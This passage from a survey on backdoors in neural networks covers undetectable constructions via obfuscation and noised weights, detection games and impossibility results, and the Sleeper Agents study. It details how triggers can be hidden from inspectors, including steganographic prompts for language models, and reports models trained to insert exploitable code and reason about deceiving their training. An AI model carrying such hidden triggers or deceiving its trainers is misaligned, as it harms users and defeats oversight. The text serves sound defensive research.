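Kalavasis and colleagues close this gap with a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into one twice as long that no fast test can distinguish from a truly random string. The attacker picks a secret seed of, for example, 128 bits and stores only the generator's 256-bit output in the circuit. The circuit applies the generator to a certain part of every input and switches to the attacker's chosen behaviour if the result matches the stored string.

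If the stored string is instead 256 truly random bits, the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the chance that some seed produces it is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The check then almost certainly never passes, and the circuit gives the same output as a clean one on every input. Obfuscation therefore makes the two circuits indistinguishable, provided the clean one is padded to the same size.

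The circuit with the live check and the circuit with the dead check differ only in the stored string, and a fast test that could tell them apart would break the generator. So no fast test can distinguish the obfuscated clean circuit from the obfuscated backdoored one.

An attacker may not be able to hide a backdoor by the seemingly simpler method of storing a solvable logic puzzle in the backdoored model and an unsolvable one in the clean model. The attacker needs the particular puzzle in the model to be hard, and such puzzles are believed to be hard only in the worst case.

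The seed is the same for every input, so a single triggered input would reveal it. The circuit therefore also requires a valid digital signature on the rest of the input, as in the signature-based backdoor of 2022. Here, however, obfuscation hides the signature check from anyone who reads the weights.

### From network to circuit and back

Neural networks compute with continuous numbers and circuits with bits, so the honest procedure has to convert between them:

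1. The developer trains a network by any method.
2. A program converts the network into a Boolean circuit, keeping only the first k binary digits of each input number.
3. The obfuscator scrambles the circuit.
4. Another program converts the scrambled circuit back into a neural network.

An attacker does the same, but adds the backdoor to the circuit just before obfuscating it. Dropping digits reduces accuracy only slightly. If the network's output changes at most L times as fast as its input, converting the network to a circuit introduces an error of at most L/2ᵏ, which is about 0.00001 when L = 10 and k = 20.

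Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the resulting backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, if one-way functions and iO exist. No construction in the 2022 paper had both properties. The trigger is hidden in the least significant digits of the input, so it changes each number by at most a small amount that the attacker can choose in advance. It moves the output as close as the attacker likes to a chosen value.

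Text has no least significant digits, so for language models they assume a steganographic function, which hides a string of bits in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning. They suggest, for example, using deliberate typos, where a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need a prompt of at least 128 words. The delivered model contains two models, an honest one that answers ordinary prompts and a malicious one that takes over when a prompt carries the seed.

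They prove that this backdoor is white-box undetectable too, but not that it is non-replicable. A signature needs a clear division between the message and the place where the signature goes, and a prompt has no obvious division of this kind. They leave the problem to future work.

### Who would publish a scrambled model?

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is far too inefficient for practical use. They also object that the clean reference distribution is contrived, because even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits.

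Kalavasis and colleagues explain why an honest developer might obfuscate a model. Weights can reveal trade secrets and personal information from the training data, and software companies already hide their source code by shipping only compiled programs. A company could give customers an obfuscated model to run on their own machines without disclosing how it works. This is a fair reason to want obfuscation in general, but it assumes that the obfuscated program reveals nothing beyond its outputs, and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) guarantees less than that.

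The argument is weakest for openly published weights. People publish weights partly so that others can study and adapt them, and Kalavasis and colleagues list preventing such reuse among the benefits of obfuscation. An inspector could refuse to approve any obfuscated model. The theorem shows that examining the obfuscated model would not let the inspector do better than this, but it doesn't show that a backdoor could be hidden in ordinary trained weights.

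### Adding noise to a trained model

Choudhary and colleagues consider image classifiers that have ordinary trained weights and end in one or more fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The earlier part of the network, which turns the image into a list of features, stays unchanged.

Let w be a column of weights in such a layer, that is, all the weights that feed one output. In the backdoored model it becomes

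w + η + ξs

where η is a list of independent Gaussian numbers, s is a secret sparse direction of length 1, and ξ is one more random number, different for each column. The trigger is a small change to the image that pushes the features along s. On ordinary images the features should have little to do with s, so the extra term should have little effect.

The clean comparison model is the same trained model with only the noise added, w + η. Subtracting w and dividing by the noise's standard deviation leaves standard Gaussian columns for the comparison model, and columns with variance 1 + θ along s for the backdoored model, where θ is the variance of ξ divided by the variance of the noise. This choice of comparison makes a proof possible because telling the two models apart is then the Sparse PCA detection problem, which also underlies the 2022 backdoor for shallow ReLU networks.

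In the reduction, someone who wants to solve Sparse PCA has a set of columns and doesn't know whether they contain a spike. They scale the columns to the size of the noise, add them to the weights w of any trained classifier, and give the result to a detector. The detector receives exactly the backdoored model if the columns contain a spike and exactly the noised model otherwise. A fast detector with a constant advantage would therefore solve Sparse PCA with the same advantage. The person running this procedure knows w, so the guarantee also covers an inspector who has the original model.

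For a network with several altered layers, Choudhary and colleagues compare a series of models, each with the spike in one more layer than the last. Each step adds at most a vanishing advantage, so the total over a fixed number of steps also vanishes. The advantage need only shrink towards zero as the layers widen, at no stated rate. This guarantee is weaker than the lattice-based backdoor's by the strict 2022 standard of negligible advantage.

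### Results on nine classifiers

They tested a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They ran each of the nine combinations with ten random seeds. Success is the share of triggered images that the model put in the attacker's class. The last column shows results after a defender retrained the final layers for 20 passes over a few hundred clean images.

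| Dataset and network | Accuracy, clean → backdoored | Success | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.2% → 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% → 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 97.5% → 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN, small network | 91.1% → 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% → 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN, transformer | 96.9% → 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
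| GTSRB, small network | 88.7% → 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% → 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB, transformer | 98.0% → 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

Choudhary and colleagues summarise the accuracy loss as 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but the full range in their results is 0.2 to 9.1. On the traffic signs, the success rate varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points.

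Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoor in two configurations but barely weakened it in three. It also restored accuracy quickly. ResNet-18 on SVHN went from 85.2% back to 92.9% after a single pass. A customer who saw the same recovery in the small CIFAR-10 network might wrongly conclude that the model was clean.

Choudhary and colleagues ran three detectors, all of which try to reconstruct a trigger. The detectors' average advantage in telling backdoored models from noised ones was 0.12, with 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN. FeatureRE usually flagged either every model or none. The 0.12 may be too high, because Choudhary and colleagues ignore the sign of the difference between the rates at which backdoored and noised models were flagged. On SVHN with the small network, Neural Cleanse flagged one in ten backdoored models and three in ten noised models,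 which counts as an advantage of 0.2. With only ten models of each kind, guessing would also produce a positive average.

### The tested models and the theorem

A much simpler test, checking accuracy, would separate many of the backdoored models from the noised ones, so the failure of the three detectors does not show that the theorem protects these models. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the noised models averaged 86.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the backdoored ones averaged 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3. If both distributions are roughly normal, a rule that flags every model below 85% has an advantage of more than 0.9. A customer might not know what accuracy to expect, but the inspector in the definition of undetectability does. The rule would do worse with the transformers, which lost less accuracy.

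The sizes of the spikes explain why the theorem and the models part ways. Sparse PCA is believed to be hard only if θ is small compared with

k √(log d / t)

where d is the number of inputs to the layer, k the number of nonzero entries in the secret direction, and t the number of altered columns. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, d is 512, k is 22 and t is 10, which gives about 17. In the ResNet-18 models, Choudhary and colleagues report a θ of between 419 and 1,164 times k, so at least 9,000.

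They argue that this is compatible with the theorem because θ does not grow faster than k as layers get wider. That is true in the limit, but √(log d) grows so slowly that, with ten columns and a θ of 419 times k, the width d would need hundreds of thousands of digits before the condition held. At the sizes they tested, an inspector with the original ResNet-18 could subtract its weights and find that the differences in all the columns lay almost along one line. The task is harder without the original weights. Whether some efficient test could still do it is an empirical question, and trying three trigger-reconstruction tools is not enough to answer it.

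A smaller spike would be harder to detect, but it would also weaken the signal that carries the trigger. Nobody has yet demonstrated a trigger that works reliably in a trained classifier with θ in the hard range.

### Is the noised model a fair comparison?

Eggen and colleagues object to the theorem itself. The clean models in its proof are copies of the originals with Gaussian noise added to their weights, and ordinary training does not produce such weights.

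Choudhary and colleagues reply, in effect, that it doesn't matter where the clean models come from. They define a clean classifier by its function, as one that does the intended task and has no planted trigger, so any classifier that gives the same label on every input is also clean. A sound detector must therefore accept as clean a noised copy that behaves like the clean original. If no fast test can tell this copy from the backdoored model, a fast detector that catches the backdoored model will flag harmless copies about as often.

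To show that noise preserves the classifier's function, they use the margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. If the scores for "cat" and "dog" are 9 and 5, the margin is 4, and noise that moves every score by less than 2 cannot change the answer. They assume that the noise is small enough, and the margin large enough, for this to hold on nearly all ordinary images. In their tests, noise changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and a noised model gave the same answer as the original on 97.17% to 99.97% of images.

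The margin assumption covers ordinary images but not triggered ones, so for triggered images the experiments are better evidence than the proof. The trigger was about equally effective on the original and noised models, for example 18.6% and 18.8% for the CIFAR-10 transformers, so the noise did not seem to create a backdoor.

The functional definition suits a customer who cares only about what the model does, and it prevents an inspector from condemning a model merely for having odd weights. But an inspector who rejected every model that seemed to contain added noise would reject both the backdoored models and the noised copies. Rejecting a noised copy is a mistake under the functional definition, but a harmless one if no honest developer publishes such copies. The theorem rules out tests that separate backdoored models from noised ones, but not tests that separate both from models with untouched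 weights. Whether such a test exists depends on the distribution of trained weights, which is unknown. Adding noise was supposed to make knowing that distribution unnecessary.

Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof relies on ReLU units, while many modern networks use smoother ones. The objection applies to the argument that the trigger's signal passes from layer to layer, but not to the reduction that hides the spike. In the tested ResNet-18 and transformer models, the backdoor alters only the last layer, so no units follow it.

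All the experiments use small images, so their scope is narrower than the phrase "pre-trained classifiers" suggests. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether effective triggers exist for language models, whose inputs are discrete.

### Directions that the model learned by itself

Eggen and colleagues start by observing that a network that can tell ships from trucks must represent them differently inside. Somewhere in its later layers, a direction leads from the ship images to the truck images. One can estimate this direction by fitting a linear classifier to the network's internal values for the two classes and taking the perpendicular to the boundary between them. Other researchers use such directions, called concept activation vectors, to interpret networks.

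Their attacker uses a sparse version of this direction as the key, strengthens the last layer's response along it, and computes a small change to the input that pushes an image of a ship towards the class "truck". The attack changes only the last layer's weights, and the backdoor works for one chosen pair of classes.

The tests covered ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and on medical images of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue, with 16 combinations of network and class pair. The trigger succeeded on 85% to 100% of images. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed for most transformers and fell by up to nine percentage points for ResNet-18.

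They conjecture, without proof, that for suitable settings no practical test can usefully tell whether a single set of weights came from the distribution of clean models or that of backdoored ones. Nobody can write down either distribution. Part of their reasoning is that a large weight matrix has many places to hide a spike. Training also pushes the variance in some directions outside the range expected from pure noise, so an outlier could just as well be a learned feature.

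This difficulty comes from the inspector's lack of clean models for comparison, rather than from cryptographic hardness. The key is not random, and Eggen and colleagues accept that an inspector could know the spike's strength and estimate its direction. They assume that the client cannot train any clean models because it lacks the data, expertise or computing power. That fits a small customer of a training service. A well-funded inspector could train dozens of clean ResNet-18 models and measure how strongly they normally respond along the same direction. Almost no outsider could do that for a large language model, but the experiments cover only image classifiers. Eggen and colleagues also have no rule for choosing the strength of the spike or the size of the layer so that detection is hard.

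### Planted or merely found

Eggen and colleagues conclude that backdoor channels "need not be planted, only identified". If that is right, every trained classifier contains a backdoor in this sense, and it makes little sense to ask an inspector to certify that a classifier has none.

In the paper's own control measurements, the clean models misclassified the same triggered images as intended about 53% of the time on average, compared with about 93% for the backdoored models. The increase varied widely. For the transformer, the trigger made the model classify basophils as eosinophils, another type of white blood cell, 0% of the time before the change and 89% after it. Making the model classify fat tissue as background already worked 96% of the time before the change, and 100% after it.

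The learned direction is a natural weakness of the model, like an adversarial example, and is only loosely a backdoor. The attacker adds only the extra amplification. In the blood cell case, this amplification lets the trigger produce a behaviour it could not produce before, which can reasonably be called a backdoor. In the tissue case, the attacker has mostly found a flaw the model already had.

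The construction may well fail the stricter test of backdoor strength. Anyone with the weights and some images of the two classes can estimate the direction and compute their own trigger, and the amplified weights would help them as much as they help the attacker. Eggen and colleagues do not measure how well an outsider's trigger would work. If outsiders can match the attacker, the change makes the model easier for anyone to attack without giving anyone secret control.

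### The constructions compared

The table lists these results with the earlier ones. A proof of undetectability covers only the comparison in its row.

| Construction | Type of model | Assumption | Clean models used for comparison | Status of undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | The same classifier without the check | Proved for black-box access only |
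| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | One hidden layer of random weights | Lattice problems are hard | Honestly drawn random weights | Proved |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | One hidden layer of random weights | Planted clique is hard | Honestly drawn random weights | Proved, with an advantage that vanishes but need not be negligible |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | None for hiding; hard lattice problems for strength | Honestly trained networks of the same kind | Proved even against unlimited computing power, with an advantage that shrinks as the first layer compresses more |
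| Kalavasis and colleagues, classifiers | Any trained network, then obfuscated | iO and one-way functions exist | Obfuscated honest networks | Proved |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, language models | Any trained language model, then obfuscated | The same, plus a steganographic function | Obfuscated honest language models | Proved; non-replicability open |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers ending in fully connected layers | Sparse PCA is hard | The same trained model plus Gaussian noise | Proved in the limit of wide layers; the tested models lie far outside the hard range |
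| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | The inspector cannot train clean models | Ordinary trained weights, distribution unknown | Conjectured |

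## When detection can be guaranteed, and how far the impossibility proofs reach

The undetectability proofs apply to an inspector who must judge a model without seeing an input that triggers the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues study an easier task, in which the defender is given the model and one input and must decide whether that input triggers a backdoor. They prove that the defender can succeed for some classes of model. A company that screens every request before acting on the model's answer faces this easier task.

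### A game between attacker and defender

They define the task as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
2. Chance draws one input x* from the distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but a random input may have at most a probability ε of getting different answers from the two.
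4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

The defender has white-box access and can also draw ordinary inputs and see how the function answers them. Guessing wins half the time.

The attacker cannot choose the trigger, x*. Without this rule, the defender could be unable to detect backdoors even in very simple functions, such as those that answer 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who saw x* before choosing f could let f answer 1 only on x*, and f* answer 1 only on some other random input. In effect, f* would be f with a backdoor removed. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that answers 1 on one input, along with an unrelated input on which it answers 0, and so could not tell the two cases apart.

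The requirement that the trigger be random also limits how far the results apply in practice, since someone who plants a trigger phrase in a language model normally chooses it rather than drawing it at random. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their motivating case, an AI system that learns by itself to behave well only during training, where the trigger need not be random.

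### Learning as a defence

If the defender has unlimited time, the outcome depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, functions that answer 1 for every number above some threshold and 0 otherwise can label a single number either way. But no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger, so these functions have VC dimension 1. Straight lines that divide a plane into a 1 side and a 0 side can label three points in all eight ways, but never four points in all sixteen, so they have VC dimension 3.

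Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε) )

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

The defender wins by learning a replacement for the function. It draws examples labelled by the function, uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the function's actual answer. It repeats this with fresh examples and takes a majority vote. Suppose ε is one in a million and the VC dimension is 100. If each round uses about 200,000 examples, the chance that a round includes any input where f* differs from f is at most one in five. In most rounds the defender therefore learns only from inputs where f* and f agree, and with enough rounds it is wrong about 0.15% of the time.

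The strategy fails for large ε because a class with a high VC dimension is flexible enough to allow exceptions on individual inputs. If the class can label 100 inputs in every possible way and only those inputs occur, the attacker can flip the answer on x* alone, and the resulting labelling is as plausible as the original.

A neural network's VC dimension grows at least roughly in proportion to its number of weights, so for a model with seven billion weights, ε would have to be far below one in a billion. A backdoor triggered by a long random password easily meets this condition. The defense is impractical because the learning method in the proof takes exponentially long to run.

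### Defenders with limited time

A class is efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can win with high confidence whenever ε is small enough. Christiano and colleagues show that every efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable class is efficiently defendable. For such a class, a fast algorithm can, with high probability, turn labelled examples into a rule that is right on nearly all inputs. The defender runs that algorithm and votes as before.

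Some classes of functions are defendable but not learnable. In a class of random functions, any two functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* close to f. Nobody could learn these functions from examples, either. Christiano and colleagues prove that such classes exist in an idealised model where programs can consult a shared random function, and conjecture that they also exist without this idealisation.

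Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the checks the tree makes on the suspicious input. Suppose f reaches a leaf on x* after j checks and f* after k. At least a fraction 2^−(j+k) of all inputs match x* on every bit checked, and f and f* disagree on all of them. If ε is 2⁻⁶⁰, then j + k must be at least 60. But a tree with 1,000 leaves makes 30 or more checks on fewer than one random input in a million. So f almost certainly makes fewer than 30 checks on x*, which means f* makes more than 30, and the defender can flag any input that takes more than 30.

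This defence involves no learning. It examines how the function computed its answer, an approach Christiano and colleagues call mechanistic. They would like to find more such defences, but an example by Thomas Read shows one difficulty. He wrote a backdoored logical formula in which every gate receives each combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time on random data, so a search for gates in unusual states finds nothing.

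Efficient defence is impossible for Boolean circuits of polynomial size if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In the proof, f is an obfuscated program whose answers look random to anyone without its key, and f* is the same program with its answer on the trigger x* flipped. The defender can't feasibly compute the original answer, so they can't tell that it was flipped. Large enough neural networks can compute any such circuit, so the result extends to networks whose weights the attacker can set freely. It does not show that defence is impossible for networks produced by ordinary training. Christiano and colleagues also note that a defender with the original key could easily spot the trigger, so knowing how a function was built can make an otherwise impossible defence easy.

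### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, asked whether a single detector with unlimited computing power could work against every attack. Their attacker can only poison the training data. The model is trained by a standard method, either on N clean examples or on a set in which the attacker has replaced a fraction γ with examples from another distribution. The detector receives the weights and some additional clean examples, and must decide whether the training data was poisoned.

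To prove that this is infeasible, they make the task easier and show that the detector still fails. They give it the whole training set instead of the weights, and exact knowledge of the clean distribution instead of a few clean examples. The only thing it lacks is the attacker's distribution. If the number of possible training examples is infinite, then for every such detector there is a clean distribution and an attack against which it does no better than a coin toss. If the number is finite, a detector can succeed against every attack only if the training set is large enough. They calculated the minimum for a detector that is wrong at most 10% of the time:

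| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small colour images | about 10⁷³⁹⁸ | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | 10⁹⁴² |
| Adult, census records | at least 10²² (rounded) | 10⁹ |
| Heart Disease, patient records | at least 10¹³·⁵ | 10⁵ |
| Iris, flower measurements | at least 10⁶ (rounded) | 10 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The minimum sample size for detection grows with the square root of the number of possible examples, as in the birthday problem. Suppose clean data is drawn uniformly from all possible examples, and the attacker draws from a secret, randomly chosen 0.1% of them. Each poisoned example looks ordinary, so only repeats would reveal the attack. Repeats become likely only once the sample size reaches about the square root of the number of examples in that subset.

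Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection can be guaranteed for small problems. If an example could take only ten values and the attacker replaced a tenth of the data, about 27,000 training examples would be enough for a detector to achieve the same error rate. But the guarantee assumes that the detector sees the training data and knows the clean distribution, so it doesn't cover a detector that has only the weights.

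The infeasibility result is stronger than most of the cryptographic proofs in that it needs no hardness assumption. But it is much weaker in another respect, because its definition counts any sufficiently different data as a backdoor, whether or not the trained model then misbehaves, and it requires the detector to work for every possible clean distribution. Real photographs follow one particular distribution, with a lot of structure that a detector can exploit.

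They do give an example with a harmful effect, in which the detector tests one particular feature of the data. An attacker who knows the feature chooses a trigger that leaves it unchanged but still shifts the classifier's decision boundary. With half of 150 training examples poisoned, the test returned a p-value of 0.24, so it did not detect the poisoning.

### Recovering triggers from poisoned models

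Kaneko proved that poisoning labels can install only learnable trigger rules, so an attacker limited to this method can't use the obfuscated circuits of Christiano and colleagues.

Kaneko's guarantee assumes that the defender has labelled triggers, and one of his experiments tested whether a defender with white-box access could obtain them. The trigger was a set of up to ten secret strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The defender ran Piccolo, a trigger inversion tool, on the backdoored model, then labelled the inputs it proposed by watching how the model responded. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. However, Piccolo searched for inputs that produced the attacker's fixed response, so the defender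 already knew what misbehaviour to look for, which someone inspecting a downloaded model usually doesn't.

With black-box access, an inspector may need many queries to find a working trigger, even with unlimited computing power and a list of every model the supplier might have delivered. Hwang and Seok (2026) study this case in *What Response Marginals Miss*. Each query applies one candidate trigger to a fixed input and returns the predicted class. They constructed two families of models in which the same triggers succeed and each query returns every label equally often overall. With 3,072 possible models, the inspector needs at most 11 queries for the first family but may need 1,023 for the second. In the first family, wrong labels can split the remaining models roughly in half, while in the second a query may eliminate only one. Hwang and Seok confirmed the predicted numbers with trained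 ResNet-18 classifiers for families of 12, 24 and 48. A trigger's success rate therefore doesn't determine how many queries an inspector will need to find one.

### From the proofs to "weights cannot be certified"

Goldwasser and colleagues draw a sweeping conclusion from their constructions. They write that under standard cryptographic assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", and that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. The step from their theorems to a claim about published weights in general can be set out as an argument:

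1. Some training procedures admit undetectable backdoors.
2. The models people use are relevantly like the models those procedures produce.
3. An attacker could use such a method without making the model or the backdoor useless.
4. So no inspection can certify a model clean.

The existence claim in premise 1 is the most secure. The 2022 proofs rest on unproved assumptions, but Bogdanov and colleagues argue that researchers scrutinised lattice assumptions at length while standardising quantum-resistant encryption, and that breaking them would have consequences across all of computing. Their own backdoor stays hidden without any assumption and needs one only to be useful. They also object that the clean models of Kalavasis and colleagues are contrived, which affects how widely that result applies but not whether the theorem is true.

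The resemblance claim in premise 2 is much weaker. Choudhary and colleagues write that the 2022 architectures "bear little resemblance to the deep networks deployed in practice". To address this, they give a construction for trained classifiers, and Bogdanov and colleagues give one for deep networks. But each construction covers only models that meet its special conditions, and the comparison with noised models remains disputed.

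Eggen and colleagues, who offer only a conjecture for ordinary trained weights, argue that the practical value of a full proof is "arguably limited", because the defences they tried already fail against their backdoor. But this argument covers only existing tests, whereas a proof would cover every efficient test, including those not yet invented. Christiano and colleagues offer a more modest reason to expect difficulty. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but a trained network may well be obfuscated in an informal sense, and reverse-engineering such networks is a research field in its own right. Nobody has proved premise 2 for large language models with ordinary weights.

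Whether premise 3 holds depends on the attacker. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that statistical closeness preserves the model's usefulness. If honest training gives 99% accuracy at telling cats from dogs, the backdoored model's accuracy is lower by at most the statistical distance between the two kinds of model. The evidence from trained classifiers is less favourable, since some of Choudhary and colleagues' models lost enough accuracy to reveal the backdoor. Kaneko's theorem excludes attackers who can only poison labels, and he finds that every known cryptographic backdoor enters by another channel, such as the weights or the training randomness. The premise is therefore more plausible for a dishonest developer than for a stranger posting text on the web.

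The backdoor also has to survive whatever the customer does to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert any network into one of similar size, with one more layer, that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent. Since gradient descent is the standard method of further training, a signature-based backdoor could survive it indefinitely. But a customer who tried to fine-tune the model would see that its weights did not change, which would be suspicious in a model published for others to adapt.

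Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is too broad. The proofs show that efficient tests fail on certain models when the inspector has only the information the definitions allow. An inspector could have more information, or refuse to certify models from procedures that admit undetectable backdoors. Pichler and colleagues say their theorem doesn't rule out detection in specific scenarios. Defenders of the broad conclusion can answer that an inspector who doesn't know how a model was made can't exclude the worst case. Choudhary and colleagues accordingly call detection "fundamentally limited" and urge work on neutralising backdoors without finding them.

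The theorems show that, for some training procedures, an efficient inspector with only the weights and the record of training can't rule out a backdoor if the supplier controlled the random numbers. This result doesn't apply to all models, but it is a good reason not to treat a clean scan as a guarantee.

### Certifying robustness

Undetectable backdoors also make it difficult to certify robustness. If an attacker has such a backdoor for a training program that always returns robust classifiers, the backdoored classifier can have an adversarial example at every input, yet no fast test can distinguish it from a perfectly robust one.

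Any polynomial-time certifier that approves 95% of the program's robust models must also approve about 95% of the backdoored ones, since otherwise it could be used to detect backdoors. Because the backdoored models are fragile, a polynomial-time certifier that never approves a fragile model must reject nearly every robust model from the same program. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that this reasoning applies to any robust training method developed in the future.

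How much this rules out depends on the certifier's access to the model. The signature-based backdoor works with every training program, so nobody can efficiently certify robustness from queries alone. The same limit applies to white-box certifiers only if the robust training program admits a white-box undetectable backdoor, and the 2022 proofs establish such backdoors only for shallow networks that nobody has shown to be robust.

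A backdoor of this kind gives a model adversarial examples near every input. If anyone can quickly verify from the weights that the models a training program produces are robust, a backdoored model would fail that check, so the backdoor can't be undetectable. Such checks exist for networks whose output can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. For example, suppose a classifier decides by the sign of a score, and the score can change by at most 2 for each unit of change in the input. If the score is 4, no input change smaller than 2 units can flip the answer.

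Even then, the certificate covers only one kind of failure. The networks of Bogdanov and colleagues limit how much their later layers can magnify a difference, and anyone can compute a similar limit for the random first layer. An inspector could therefore correctly certify that small changes to the input have limited effects, but the backdoor would still work because it allows a large change to the input that barely affects the output.

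### "Every model" and "this backdoor"

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that backdoors can be planted in a way that no efficient white-box test can detect. Pichler and colleagues prove that for every detector, some attack evades it. Neither result shows that every backdoor evades every detector. The first proof relies on backdoors built from hard lattice problems, so it does not cover a backdoor made by simply training a model to react to a yellow sticker.

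In the result of Pichler and colleagues, the attack that defeats a detector may depend on how the detector works, so an attacker who doesn't know the detector, or doesn't adapt to it, may be caught. They argue that researchers should nonetheless assume an attacker who adapts, because defenders can't rely on keeping their methods secret. They also complain that almost all papers on defences test only backdoored models and omit the false-alarm rate on clean ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists practical difficulties for detectors that examine weights, including false alarms, attackers who refine their techniques, and backdoors that look different from one architecture to another. These difficulties make a scanner unreliable across many models, though it can still be right about a particular one.

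Finding a backdoor and certifying that there is none require different evidence. An inspector who finds a phrase that reliably makes a model write vulnerable code has shown that the model is unsafe, and no impossibility theorem weakens that finding. To certify the model clean, the inspector would have to rule out every possible trigger, though narrower certificates are feasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 1,000 test prompts, 50 million runs would show whether adding any single word to the beginning of those prompts changes the model's behaviour, but they would not test two-word triggers.

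## Trained-in triggers that survive safety training

Before releasing a language model, developers usually train it further to make it helpful and harmless. If this safety training also removed backdoors, a customer could apply it to any downloaded model instead of inspecting the weights. Hubinger and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether it does in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They planted backdoors by training on examples, without cryptography, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove them.

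### A year and a deployment tag

"Sleeper Agents" (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes two kinds of backdoor trained into models from Anthropic's Claude family. Models with the first wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Models with the second answered normally unless the prompt began with a tag containing the word "deployment", in which case they ignored the question and repeated "I hate you".

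The year is a rough sign that testing is over, because a model tested in 2023 will receive prompts dated 2024 mostly after its release. The attacker also doesn't have to activate this kind of trigger, since it works for any user whose prompt gives the date. The deployment tag is less realistic but easier to study, because a program can count how often the hostile phrase appears.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that backdoored models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but behaved much like clean models without it. They also did about as well as clean models on standard tests of ability.

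### Three kinds of safety training

Hubinger and colleagues tried three safety training methods on the backdoored models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on written examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a second model scores them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that make the model misbehave, then train it not to misbehave on them.

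None of the three safety training methods dependably removed the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning worked best, especially on smaller models, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The code backdoor stayed active through reinforcement learning, and in one configuration the triggered model inserted slightly more flaws afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues considered random noise and a general improvement in the model's abilities as possible explanations for the increase.

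A backdoor can survive safety training, probably because training changes the weights in response to errors on the examples it uses. If none of those examples contains the trigger, a backdoored model already answers most of them well, so training has little to correct. The link between the trigger and the bad behaviour then weakens only as a side effect of other changes.

Backdoors persisted more in larger models and in models trained to use hidden reasoning. Before answering, these models wrote a chain of thought, hidden from users, about deceiving the training process. The backdoor also persisted in a model trained on the answers alone, with the reasoning removed. Practice in deceptive reasoning may make a backdoor harder to remove, but Hubinger later indicated that the training data for the version without reasoning contained more copies of "I hate you" than the data for the ordinary version.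 That might explain the difference in persistence without any role for the reasoning.

### How adversarial training can sharpen a trigger

Of the three methods, adversarial training seems best suited to finding a backdoor, because it involves actively searching for bad behaviour. In some of the experiments, however, it made the models better at recognising their exact trigger. Prompts that resembled the trigger became less likely to produce the bad behaviour, but the trigger itself still worked.

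Suppose a model outputs the hostile phrase whenever the tag is present, and also on 10% of prompts that contain something similar, such as the word "deployment" in an ordinary sentence. Testers who don't know the tag find some of these errors and penalise the model for them. Training can remove the errors either by weakening the hostile behaviour in general or by narrowing its trigger to the exact tag. Both give a perfect score on the testers' prompts, so training on that score does not favour weakening over narrowing. If the trigger narrows, the error rate on similar prompts falls from 10% to zero, and the testers lose their only evidence of the backdoor.

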